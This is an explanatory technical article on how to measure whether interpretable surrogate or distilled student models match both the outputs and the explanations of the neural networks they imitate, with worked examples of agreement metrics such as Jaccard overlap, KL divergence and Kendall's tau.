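# Measuring whether a surrogate model explains its decisions as the original network does

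## What does it mean for a surrogate to explain as its teacher does?

Neural networks classify images and text accurately, but nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading the millions of numbers inside it. One remedy is to build a surrogate, a second model that people can understand and that gives the same answers as the network, and to treat its reasons as the network's. It is fairly easy to check that the two models give the same answers, but harder to check that they do so for the same reasons, which first requires defining "the same reasons".

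Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a surrogate to give nearly the same predictions as an image-labelling network. They then looked up the ten training photographs that the surrogate treats as most similar to a new one. For a photograph of a horse's head, which the network labelled "horse", the surrogate returned horses' heads. For a horse photographed from far away, it returned horses that were also far away. For a photograph of a dog, they also highlighted the pixels responsible for the similarity, and found the dog's collar, a baby next to the dog and a human finger. They concluded that the network had a correct reason for its two "horse" labels and that its decisions about dogs were unreliable.

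Both conclusions are about the network, but the evidence for them comes from the surrogate. The photographs of horses' heads would be the network's reason if its own score for "horse" depended on training with them. The collar would be part of its reason if covering the collar lowered its score for "dog". The two models could give the same label without either of these being true.

### Teacher, surrogate and student

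The teacher is the original trained network, whose reasoning people want to explain or pass on. A surrogate is a model that stands in for the teacher and whose explanations people offer as explanations of the teacher. In the horse example, the surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and stored ones. Its kernel is the function that computes this similarity. Decision trees and sets of rules are other common surrogates. A surrogate that is a network trained to imitate the teacher is called a student.

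Students usually learn by knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed as a way to compress large models into small ones. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, which turns raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Raising it to 4 gives softer probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The student trains on the softer probabilities because those of the wrong classes carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, the teacher is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. When the true labels are available, a second term in the training objective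 rewards the student for predicting them too. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) still describes the teacher's output probabilities as the typical training target.

Hinton and colleagues treat the knowledge in a network as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Their objective fits that view because it compares the models' outputs, not how either model arrived at them. Judged by outputs, the method works well. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller student network made 146 when trained without the large network's soft probabilities and 74 when also trained to match them. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. An explanation that cited similar images from that student's training set could never show a 3, although the teacher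 had learned from thousands of them.

### Training examples, prototypes and pixel maps

Explanations come in several forms, and two models' explanations are comparable only if they share one. Three forms matter most for image classifiers.

An example-based explanation points to the training examples behind a prediction, as with the ten horses.

A prototype is a stored representation of part of a training image, which a model compares with new images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a bird classifier around this idea in *This Looks Like That*. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7×7 grid of feature vectors. The model holds ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and measures the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and every cell of the grid. It converts distance into similarity with $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so closer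 matches score higher. It keeps only the best score for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these scores decides the species. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. During training, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so a person can look at it.

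A pixel map, also called a saliency map, assigns an importance value to each pixel or region of an image. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, point out that such a map is only an implicit explanation. The viewer has to infer what the model relied on, and may infer it wrongly. A bright patch over a horse's legs could mean that the model relied on the legs, the grass around them or the edge where they meet.

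Ordinary networks do not produce pixel maps by themselves. They need an explainer, a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, is among the best known. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid $A^k$ that records how strongly one learned feature is present at each location. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell, that is, how much the score for "horse" would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

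$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a small grid, 14×14 for the networks in the original experiments, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a teacher labels photographs "horse" because of a copyright watermark in the corner, while a student distilled on the same photographs gives the same labels by recognising the horse. Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that models have relied on such watermarks. A researcher could compare the teacher and student in four ways and get a different answer each time.

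- **Surrogate output with teacher output.** This is output agreement. It answers whether the surrogate would give the teacher's answer on a given input. On photographs where horses and watermarks occur together, the student does very well.
- **Surrogate explanation with teacher explanation.** This is explanation agreement. It answers whether the two models give the same reasons for the same input. The student's map covers the horse and the teacher's covers the watermark, so agreement is poor.
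- **An explanation with the behaviour of its own model.** This tests faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects what actually drives the output of the model it is said to explain. If covering the horse lowers the student's score, the student's map is faithful to the student. The teacher does not enter into it.
- **An explanation with human annotation.** This answers whether the explanation looks right to people. A common version is the localisation score, the share of a map's importance that falls inside an object outline drawn by people. The student's map scores high. The teacher's map scores close to zero, and it is correct.

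The student passes three of the four tests. It fails explanation agreement, the only one that can show that the student is a poor guide to why the teacher makes its decisions.

People have long confused the last two comparisons, and there are standard terms for telling them apart. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on a model's decisions. Its comments will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to the decisions. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

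Selvaraju and colleagues made both comparisons for Grad-CAM, neither of which involves a second model. To test faithfulness, they masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the pixel maps was 0.254. For a network that answers questions about pictures, they compared 1,374 maps with records of where people had looked, and the correlation was 0.136. The two figures cannot be compared because the tasks and networks differ.

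The same caution applies to some recent work on students. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) distilled three large image networks into four compact designs and scored the students' pixel maps by "mass" and "rank". For Grad-CAM, both scores improved in most students, which the paper interprets as a shift towards more object-centred maps. For Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant, both scores fell in some of the convolutional students. These scores describe where the students' maps lie, and a student whose map moves onto the object may be moving away from its teacher if the teacher relies on the background.

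### The vocabulary of the VXAI review

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI), gives the fullest current classification of these tests. It merges the metrics proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. It includes only metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants.

The review classifies each group of metrics in three ways. The first is by which of seven qualities the metrics test: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency or efficiency. Fidelity is the review's term for faithfulness, and the review treats it as the foundation of the other qualities because an explanation that need not be correct could be anything. The second is by type of explanation: feature attributions (which include pixel maps), concepts, examples (which include prototypes), natural language,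 or white-box surrogates, which are interpretable models that imitate a black box. The third is by how much the metrics interfere with the model, on five levels that range from looking only at the explanation to requiring specially built data or models.

The table below matches the four comparisons to entries in the review. The last column gives the number of publications the review lists for each entry.

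| Comparison | Main entry in the review | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate output with teacher output | Output faithfulness | 34 |
| Surrogate explanation with teacher explanation | Internal faithfulness | 3 |
| Explanation with its own model's behaviour | Guided perturbation fidelity | 75 |
| Explanation with human annotation | Ground-truth dataset evaluation (also covers synthetic data) | 119 |

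The review calls agreement between a surrogate's explanations and the original's "internal faithfulness." Dembinsky and colleagues explain that this measure is needed because a surrogate can perform as well as the black box without relying on the same reasoning. The typical procedure runs one attribution method on both models, takes the most important features from each, and averages the overlap. Another compares counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. Three publications is a small number compared with 119, but the review counts only work that proposes a metric, not work that uses one. It also lists internal faithfulness only under white-box surrogates, so its scheme only partly covers comparisons between a teacher and a student network.

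When someone presents a surrogate's reasons as its teacher's, a mismatch between the two counts against that claim, though not necessarily against the surrogate as a classifier. Elsewhere, the review appears to conflict with this, because it rejects the assumption that different models should all follow the same reasoning and does not count agreement between models as a mark of a good explanation. Two separately trained networks may have different and equally valid grounds for the same answer, but nobody presents one network's reasons as the other's.

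### What can serve as the teacher's side

To compare explanations, a researcher needs one from the teacher, and some teachers provide their own. The bird classifier explains a prediction with the same similarity scores that it adds up to make it. Chen and colleagues stress that this differs from maps that an analyst fits afterwards. With a prototype teacher, the researcher can therefore compare the surrogate's explanation against a definite record of which prototypes the teacher used, at which locations, and with what scores.

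The record shows that two patches matched but not what they had in common, because ordinary convolutional layers compute the features in which the model measures distance. Also, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that the prototypes in such networks usually concentrate on repetitive and redundant concepts. If several of a teacher's ten prototypes for a species are all versions of the head, a surrogate could reproduce most of them and still have learned only one part of the bird.

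An ordinary network has no such record, so the researcher has to apply an explainer to the teacher and, for a fair comparison, the same explainer to the surrogate. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes the main families of explainers. Some cover parts of the input and record the drop in the score, some use gradients, some pass the output score backwards through the layers and divide it among the pixels, and some fit a simple model around one input. Different explainers can give conflicting results for the same model and image. Agreement between the teacher's and surrogate's explanations is therefore always agreement under a particular explainer, which may be wrong.

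Grad-CAM can mark a location as evidence for a class when that location actually lowered the class's score. Suppose a feature map has two locations, each with the value 2, and the final layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −1. The first location adds 6 to the score for "horse" and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 3 and −1, to get 1, so it gives both locations an importance of 2. Draelos and Carin identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each location's value by its own gradient before summing across feature maps, giving 6 and −2. They prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, reflects the score exactly for networks that end in one fully connected layer. They also prove that the two methods coincide when a network averages each feature map before that final layer. Grad-CAM can therefore be exact for a student of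 one design and distorted for a teacher of another, and this difference alone might explain a low agreement score.

The opposite error, where an explainer makes different models appear to agree, is worse because it looks like success. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the pixel maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. With either of the two guided methods, a teacher and an untrained network of the same design would appear to agree almost perfectly.

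Guided Grad-CAM had done slightly better than Grad-CAM in the masking test of Selvaraju and colleagues (0.261 against 0.254). An explainer can therefore score highest on one test of faithfulness and fail another. The general reason, given in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A sensible minimum is to use an explainer that passes the randomisation test and to repeat the comparison with a second one built on a different principle.

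### Basic measures of agreement

The last step is to score how similar the surrogate's explanation is to the teacher's on each input, then average the scores over many inputs. Which similarity measure to use depends on whether the explanation is a set or a list of values.

For sets, such as ten training images, the standard measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both sets together:

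$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the teacher's ten images and the surrogate's ten have five in common, there are 15 distinct images and the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Some researchers divide by the length of the list instead, which gives 5/10, or 0.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the overlap in the *k* combinations of inputs that most affect a language model's output. Distilled students shared more of these combinations with the teacher than undistilled students did. These measures ignore order and strength, so an image in first place counts as much as one in tenth.

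Pixel maps are lists of values, and three measures are common. Cosine similarity multiplies the two maps cell by cell, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's own average from its cells. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces the values with their ranks and then computes the Pearson correlation. All three reach 1 at perfect agreement. Maps of four regions are enough to show how they differ:

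| Teacher's map | Surrogate's map | Cosine | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.78 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, the surrogate's values are twice the teacher's, and none of the measures detects this. In the second row, the teacher relies overwhelmingly on one region while the surrogate spreads its reliance, and rank correlation does not detect the difference. The last row shows that cosine similarity can mislead when reported alone. The surrogate's most important region is the teacher's least important one, but the cosine is still 0.78. It is this high because both maps give every region a positive value and the values within each map do not differ much. Two maps with no highlighted region in common would have a cosine of 0.

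All of these are in current use. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) averages pixel maps over patches of 8×8 pixels and reports the Pearson correlation between student and teacher. *Learning to Reason* (2026) uses the average squared difference between the maps, which does depend on scale. For the first row of the table it is 4.5, where perfect agreement would be 0. *XD-RCDepth* (2025), on estimating distances from radar and camera data, includes one minus the cosine between Grad-CAM-style maps in the student's training objective. A high cosine after training is weak evidence that the two models reason alike, because the student was trained to increase it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same worry about any metric that is also used as a training target.

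The same measure can compare explanations or outputs. *What Do Students Learn?* also uses cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap, but applies them to outputs, namely the teacher's average class probabilities and the pattern of another model's mistakes.

Some studies compare explanations only by eye. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification* (2025) concludes from the appearance of teacher and student heatmaps that the student successfully mimics the teacher's attention. The randomisation experiments by Adebayo and colleagues give reason to distrust such comparisons. For two of the explainers they tested, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after they randomised several blocks of the network. Rank correlation on absolute values also stayed high. When they kept the plus and minus signs, which separate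 evidence for a class from evidence against it, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

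## How is agreement between the outputs of surrogate and teacher measured?

The surrogate's outputs must match the teacher's before their explanations can be compared. If the teacher labels a photograph "horse" and the surrogate labels it "dog", an explanation of the surrogate's label cannot explain the teacher's. Comparing the two models' accuracy on a test set is a common but poor way to check whether their outputs match.

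Suppose two models each label 66 of 100 photographs correctly. Both are right on 44 photographs, and each is right alone on another 22. Both are wrong on the last 12, and they give the same wrong label on two of these. Their accuracy is identical, but they give the same label on only 46 photographs, roughly what we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Two models with 66% accuracy can agree on as few as 32 photographs or on all 100.

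### The agreement rate

The top-1 agreement rate is the share of inputs on which both models give their highest probability to the same class:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_T(x_i)=\hat y_S(x_i)\}$$

Here $\hat y_T$ and $\hat y_S$ are the labels from the teacher and the surrogate, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Because the formula does not include the true label, a surrogate that corrects the teacher's mistakes scores lower than one that repeats them.

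Accuracy limits how often two models can agree. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with three unrelated models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 95% model can agree with the 55% model on at most 60% of inputs, but must agree with the 75% model on at least 70%, even though neither was trained to copy it. To separate copying from agreement that comes from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. If both students agree with that teacher equally often, they do so because they are good classifiers.

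The agreement rate uses only the top label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities, $p_j$ from the teacher and $q_j$ from the student, and is zero when they are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

A student can match the teacher well on one measure and poorly on the other. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and the student gives them 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the labels match but the divergence is 0.31. If the teacher gives two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and the student gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the labels differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. The agreement rate overstates the harm of the second case to explanations, because the teacher's two probabilities were almost equal.

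### How closely distilled students match their teachers

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested the conventional view that a student learns to reproduce its teacher through distillation. Their students had the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. For an easy task, they trained a small teacher network on 200 handwritten digits, then distilled it using the full digit set and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. The student gave the same label as the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

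On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) distilled from another ResNet-20 gave the same label as its teacher on only 77.2% of test images. The teacher's accuracy was 70.5%. Teachers that averaged several networks were easier to copy, but the best recipe for a teacher of five larger networks reached only 86% agreement. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, agreement rose from 85.5% with one network as the teacher to 88.4% with five. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

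The main obstacle was optimisation rather than the students' size, since doubling their depth added only two or three points. A ResNet-20 student matched 79% of its teacher's labels on the images it was trained on, and 83.3% after almost 17 times as much training. It matched nearly all of them when its weights started 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's. A matching set of weights therefore exists, but ordinary training from a random start does not reach it.

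A student can agree with a teacher on most labels without learning from it. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 students on ImageNet with and without a ResNet-34 teacher. The student trained without the teacher matched 76.8% of its labels, and distillation raised this by only 4.4 points, to 81.2%. Students with nearly the same accuracy also differed in agreement. One that learned to match the teacher's internal attention maps was about as accurate as the student trained without a teacher (69.7% against 69.8%) but matched fewer of the teacher's labels (74.9%). Distillation made far more difference when there were only 50 training images per class, raising agreement from 24.8% to 55.5%.

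Stanton and colleagues also found that students that matched their teacher more closely were not always more accurate. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) revised this finding in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They varied how much of the teacher's training data the student received, and found that the students whose agreement rose most also gained most in accuracy, although agreement always stayed below 100%. By contrast, Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found roughly the same agreement in every pair of networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, whether or not accuracy improved. The two findings may be compatible. Yaşar's statistically significant accuracy gains were about 0.2 points, too small to show much about whether agreement rises with accuracy, while those of Lanzillotta and colleagues reached 25 points on CIFAR-100.

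*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. It compares each student with two controls. One starts from the same weights as the teacher but trains on the true labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other is distilled from a fake teacher that gives every class the same probability. The study counts knowledge as transferred only if the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are on most of its measures. By this standard, transfer was often marginal and varied between datasets.

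Where transfer was substantial, agreement usually rose more on inputs that the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This may be partly because any competent model already agrees with the teacher on most of the inputs that the teacher labels correctly, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat the copied mistakes as a safety concern, which they are when the student will replace its teacher. But a surrogate used to explain the teacher needs to copy them, because it cannot explain a mistake that it does not make.

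Small students may be unable to copy much from their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average. But one student with a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. Interpretable surrogates are often small too, so their agreement with the teacher needs to be measured. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a student's retained test score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

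### GPEX: fitting Gaussian processes to the teacher's scores

A distilled network is as hard to interpret as its teacher. GPEX, the method of Akbarnejad and colleagues that produced the horse explanations, instead builds a surrogate that predicts from an input's similarity to stored images. It fits one Gaussian process to each of the teacher's outputs, so a teacher with ten classes requires ten processes. The teacher stays fixed during fitting.

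Each process has its own kernel, which measures how similar two images are. A network $f$ turns each image into a list of 20 numbers, and the kernel is the inner product of the two lists, $f(x)^\top f(x')$. GPEX learns $f$ during fitting. Each process also stores a set of images, called inducing points, with the teacher's score for each one. Akbarnejad and colleagues use the whole training set as inducing points.

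To predict the score for a new image $x$, the process combines the stored scores $v$ into a posterior mean $\mu(x)$ and computes a variance $s^2(x)$, which expresses its uncertainty:

$$\mu(x)=k^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}v, \qquad s^2(x)=f(x)^\top f(x)-k^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k$$

Here $k$ lists the similarities between the new image and the inducing points, $K$ holds the similarities among the inducing points, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ is a small constant.

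Suppose there are two inducing points, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and the teacher's "horse" scores for them are 4 and −1. A new photograph has similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If we ignore $\sigma^2$ and take each photograph's similarity to itself as 1, the mean is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 and the variance is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Another photograph has similarity 0.1 to both inducing points, so its mean is 0.3. Its variance is 0.98, which is higher because the photograph is much less similar to the inducing points.

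The loss pulls the mean towards the teacher's score $g(x)$. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\frac{(\mu(x)-g(x))^2}{s^2(x)}+\log s^2(x)$$

If the mean misses the teacher's score by 0.5, the first term is 0.78 for the first photograph and 0.26 for the second. The first term therefore pulls the mean toward the teacher's score most strongly where the variance is small, and only weakly where no similar training image exists. The second term stops the fitting from lowering the loss simply by making the variance large everywhere.

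Akbarnejad and colleagues fit the Gaussian processes on mixtures of two training images, $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$, with $\lambda$ drawn between −1 and 2. Fitting on the training images alone would barely constrain the kernel, because those images are also the inducing points, where the mean matches the teacher almost regardless of the kernel.

They measure agreement by the Pearson correlation between each teacher output and the mean of the corresponding process, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, the MNIST handwritten digits, microscope images of colon tissue, and photographs of dogs and wolves. They show the correlations in a bar chart without giving the numbers, and describe the match as almost perfect on the first three datasets and weaker on dogs and wolves. The dogs and wolves dataset has only 2,000 images, 80% of which are used for training. They suggest that with so few inducing points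 the mean is not flexible enough to match the teacher's outputs.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this. It used random subsets of the training images as inducing points, with five draws at each subset size. The surrogate matched the teacher closely only when it had many inducing points. With small subsets, the correlation also depended heavily on which images were drawn, so a correlation from one small random subset is weak evidence of how well the method can do on that teacher.

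The accuracy figures give a different picture from the correlations:

| Dataset | Teacher accuracy (%) | GPEX accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 92.26 | 3.17 |
| MNIST | 99.56 | 99.41 | 0.15 |
| Colon tissue | 96.80 | 93.60 | 3.20 |
| Dogs and wolves | 80.50 | 78.75 | 1.75 |

The dogs and wolves set has the weakest correlations, but its accuracy gap is smaller than those for CIFAR-10 and colon tissue. On CIFAR-10, the correlations are close to 1, but the accuracy gap means that the surrogate and teacher label at least 317 of the 10,000 test images differently. Akbarnejad and colleagues report that most disagreements occur where some outputs are very close together or all are near zero. The teacher's decisions are least clear in these cases, which may be the ones people most want explained.

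### A kernel from the teacher's own gradients

GPEX learns its kernel with a ResNet-50, which is deeper than the ResNet-18 used in three of the four teachers. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compute their kernel from the teacher itself.

The neural tangent kernel is built from the gradient of the teacher's score with respect to its parameters. For one image $x$ and one class $c$, this gradient $g^c(x)$ gives how much the score would change if each parameter rose slightly. The kernel is the inner product of two images' gradients, and it is large when the same small change to the parameters would shift both images' scores in the same direction. A training step on one image moves the parameters along that image's gradient, so it also changes the scores of images with similar gradients. In theory, an infinitely wide network is equivalent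 to a model that uses this kernel. For real networks the match is only approximate, so researchers have to measure it.

The full kernel compares every class with every other class for every pair of images. With 10 classes and 50,000 images, it is a table of 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. Engel and colleagues use a smaller version, the trace neural tangent kernel, which compares each class only with itself and adds up the results:

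$$\kappa(x,x')=\frac{\sum_c g^c(x)\cdot g^c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g^c(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g^c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

This table is a hundred times smaller. The denominator makes the kernel a cosine similarity, so every image has similarity 1 to itself. With a single class and two parameters, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

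The surrogate is a linear model on top of the kernel. For each class, it scores a new image $x$ by taking a weighted sum of the image's similarities to all the training images and adding a constant. The scores are $W\kappa(x,X)+b$, where $\kappa(x,X)$ lists the similarities, $W$ holds one weight for each pair of class and training image, and $b$ holds one constant for each class.

Engel and colleagues fit $W$ and $b$ to the true labels rather than the teacher's outputs, so the teacher influences the surrogate only through the kernel. This makes agreement more informative than for GPEX, which directly optimizes for a match. But the surrogate could also match the teacher simply because both have learned the same labels.

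### Kendall's tau and two companion measures

To compare this surrogate with its teacher, Engel and colleagues use three measures. The main one is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For each test image, they take the probability that each model gives to the correct class. They then go through all pairs of images. A pair is concordant if both models give the higher probability to the same image, and discordant if not:

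$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{\text{concordant}+\text{discordant}}$$

Suppose the teacher's probabilities for four images are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the surrogate's are 0.70, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10. The two models order five of the six pairs of images the same way and disagree only on the first two images, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. Engel and colleagues chose a rank measure because a surrogate with a tau of 1 differs from the teacher only by a rescaling, which a fitted curve can undo.

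The second measure is the test accuracy differential, the surrogate's test accuracy minus the teacher's. They report it for comparison with earlier work but consider it flawed because it ignores which images each model gets right.

The third measure is the misclassification coincidence rate, which is the number of images to which both models give the same wrong label, divided by the number that at least one model gets wrong. For the two 66% models above, the rate is 2/56, or 0.04, although their accuracy differential is zero. The rate makes up for a limitation of tau, which uses one probability per image and so does not reflect which wrong class a model prefers.

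Across eight settings, the trace kernel gave tau values from 0.70 to 0.88:

| Teacher | Data | Accuracy differential (points) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | MNIST, two classes | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST, two classes | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR, two classes | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional network | Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two classes | −2.2 | 0.882 |
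| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base (a language model) | CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | −0.1 | 0.78 |

The clothing classifier has the largest accuracy gap but the highest tau, while the fully connected network has the smallest gap and almost the lowest tau. A tau of 0.70 means the two models order 85% of image pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.88 means they do so for 94%.

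The contrast is sharper when the teacher stays the same and only the kernel changes. For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues compared six kernels:

| Kernel | Accuracy differential (points) | Tau | Misclassification coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | −0.30 | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| Embedding kernel (activations from many layers) | −0.32 | 0.768 | 0.80 |
| Trace kernel, compressed gradients | −0.20 | 0.737 | 0.77 |
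| Trace kernel without the denominator | −0.52 | 0.658 | 0.65 |
| Conjugate kernel (activations before the final layer) | −0.20 | 0.630 | 0.73 |
| Pseudo kernel (adds up the classes first), compressed gradients | −0.30 | 0.407 | 0.71 |

All six surrogates come within about half a point of the teacher's accuracy, but tau ranges from 0.41 to 0.78. The first and last kernels differ from the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, to two decimal places. Anyone who checked only accuracy would consider them equally good surrogates and might choose between them by computing time. The trace kernel took 389 hours to compute and the pseudo kernel about seven minutes. The compressed trace kernel is a reasonable compromise, with a computing time of 1.12 hours and a tau of 0.737.

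The kernels rank differently by misclassification coincidence rate, with the embedding kernel first. The two measures conflict more for the language model, where the conjugate kernel has the highest coincidence rate (0.91) and almost the lowest tau (0.52). Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to say which kernel is best. One likely reason for the conflict is that tau depends on all images, while the coincidence rate depends only on those that at least one model gets wrong. An accurate teacher gives most images a probability close to 1, and swapping 0.998 and 0.999 lowers tau as much as swapping 0.2 and 0.9. The coincidence rate is the more relevant measure for explaining mistakes.

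They also tried fitting the linear model to the teacher's outputs, as in distillation. This lowered tau for the trace kernel from 0.78 to 0.44 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on the language model, although one would expect it to improve agreement. They speculate that fitting to the true labels works better because the surrogate then solves the same optimisation problem as the teacher did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because fitting to the teacher's outputs raised tau for the pseudo kernel on ResNet18 from 0.41 to 0.67.

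### The case against Pearson correlation

Engel and colleagues reject Pearson correlation, the measure that GPEX relies on, because it can be close to 1 for two models whose only connection is that both are accurate. In their thought experiment, two independent models separate two equally common classes and are almost always right. Each model outputs 0 for one class and 1 for the other, plus a little random noise. On a scatter plot of one model's outputs against the other's, nearly all the points lie in two tight clouds, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A straight line through the clouds fits very well, so the Pearson correlation is close to 1. It is 0.99 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and both models are always right.

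Inside each cloud, however, there is no relation between the models, and Kendall's tau detects this. Half of all image pairs have one image from each class, and both models order these the same way. In the other half, both images are from the same class and the models agree on their order only by chance, so concordant and discordant pairs cancel out and tau is about 0.5. When Engel and colleagues made the second model a noisy copy of the first, tau rose to 0.75 while the Pearson correlation stayed near 1. In their simulations, tau was also the slowest to approach 1 as the noise shrank, so it separates good surrogates from very good ones over a wider range.

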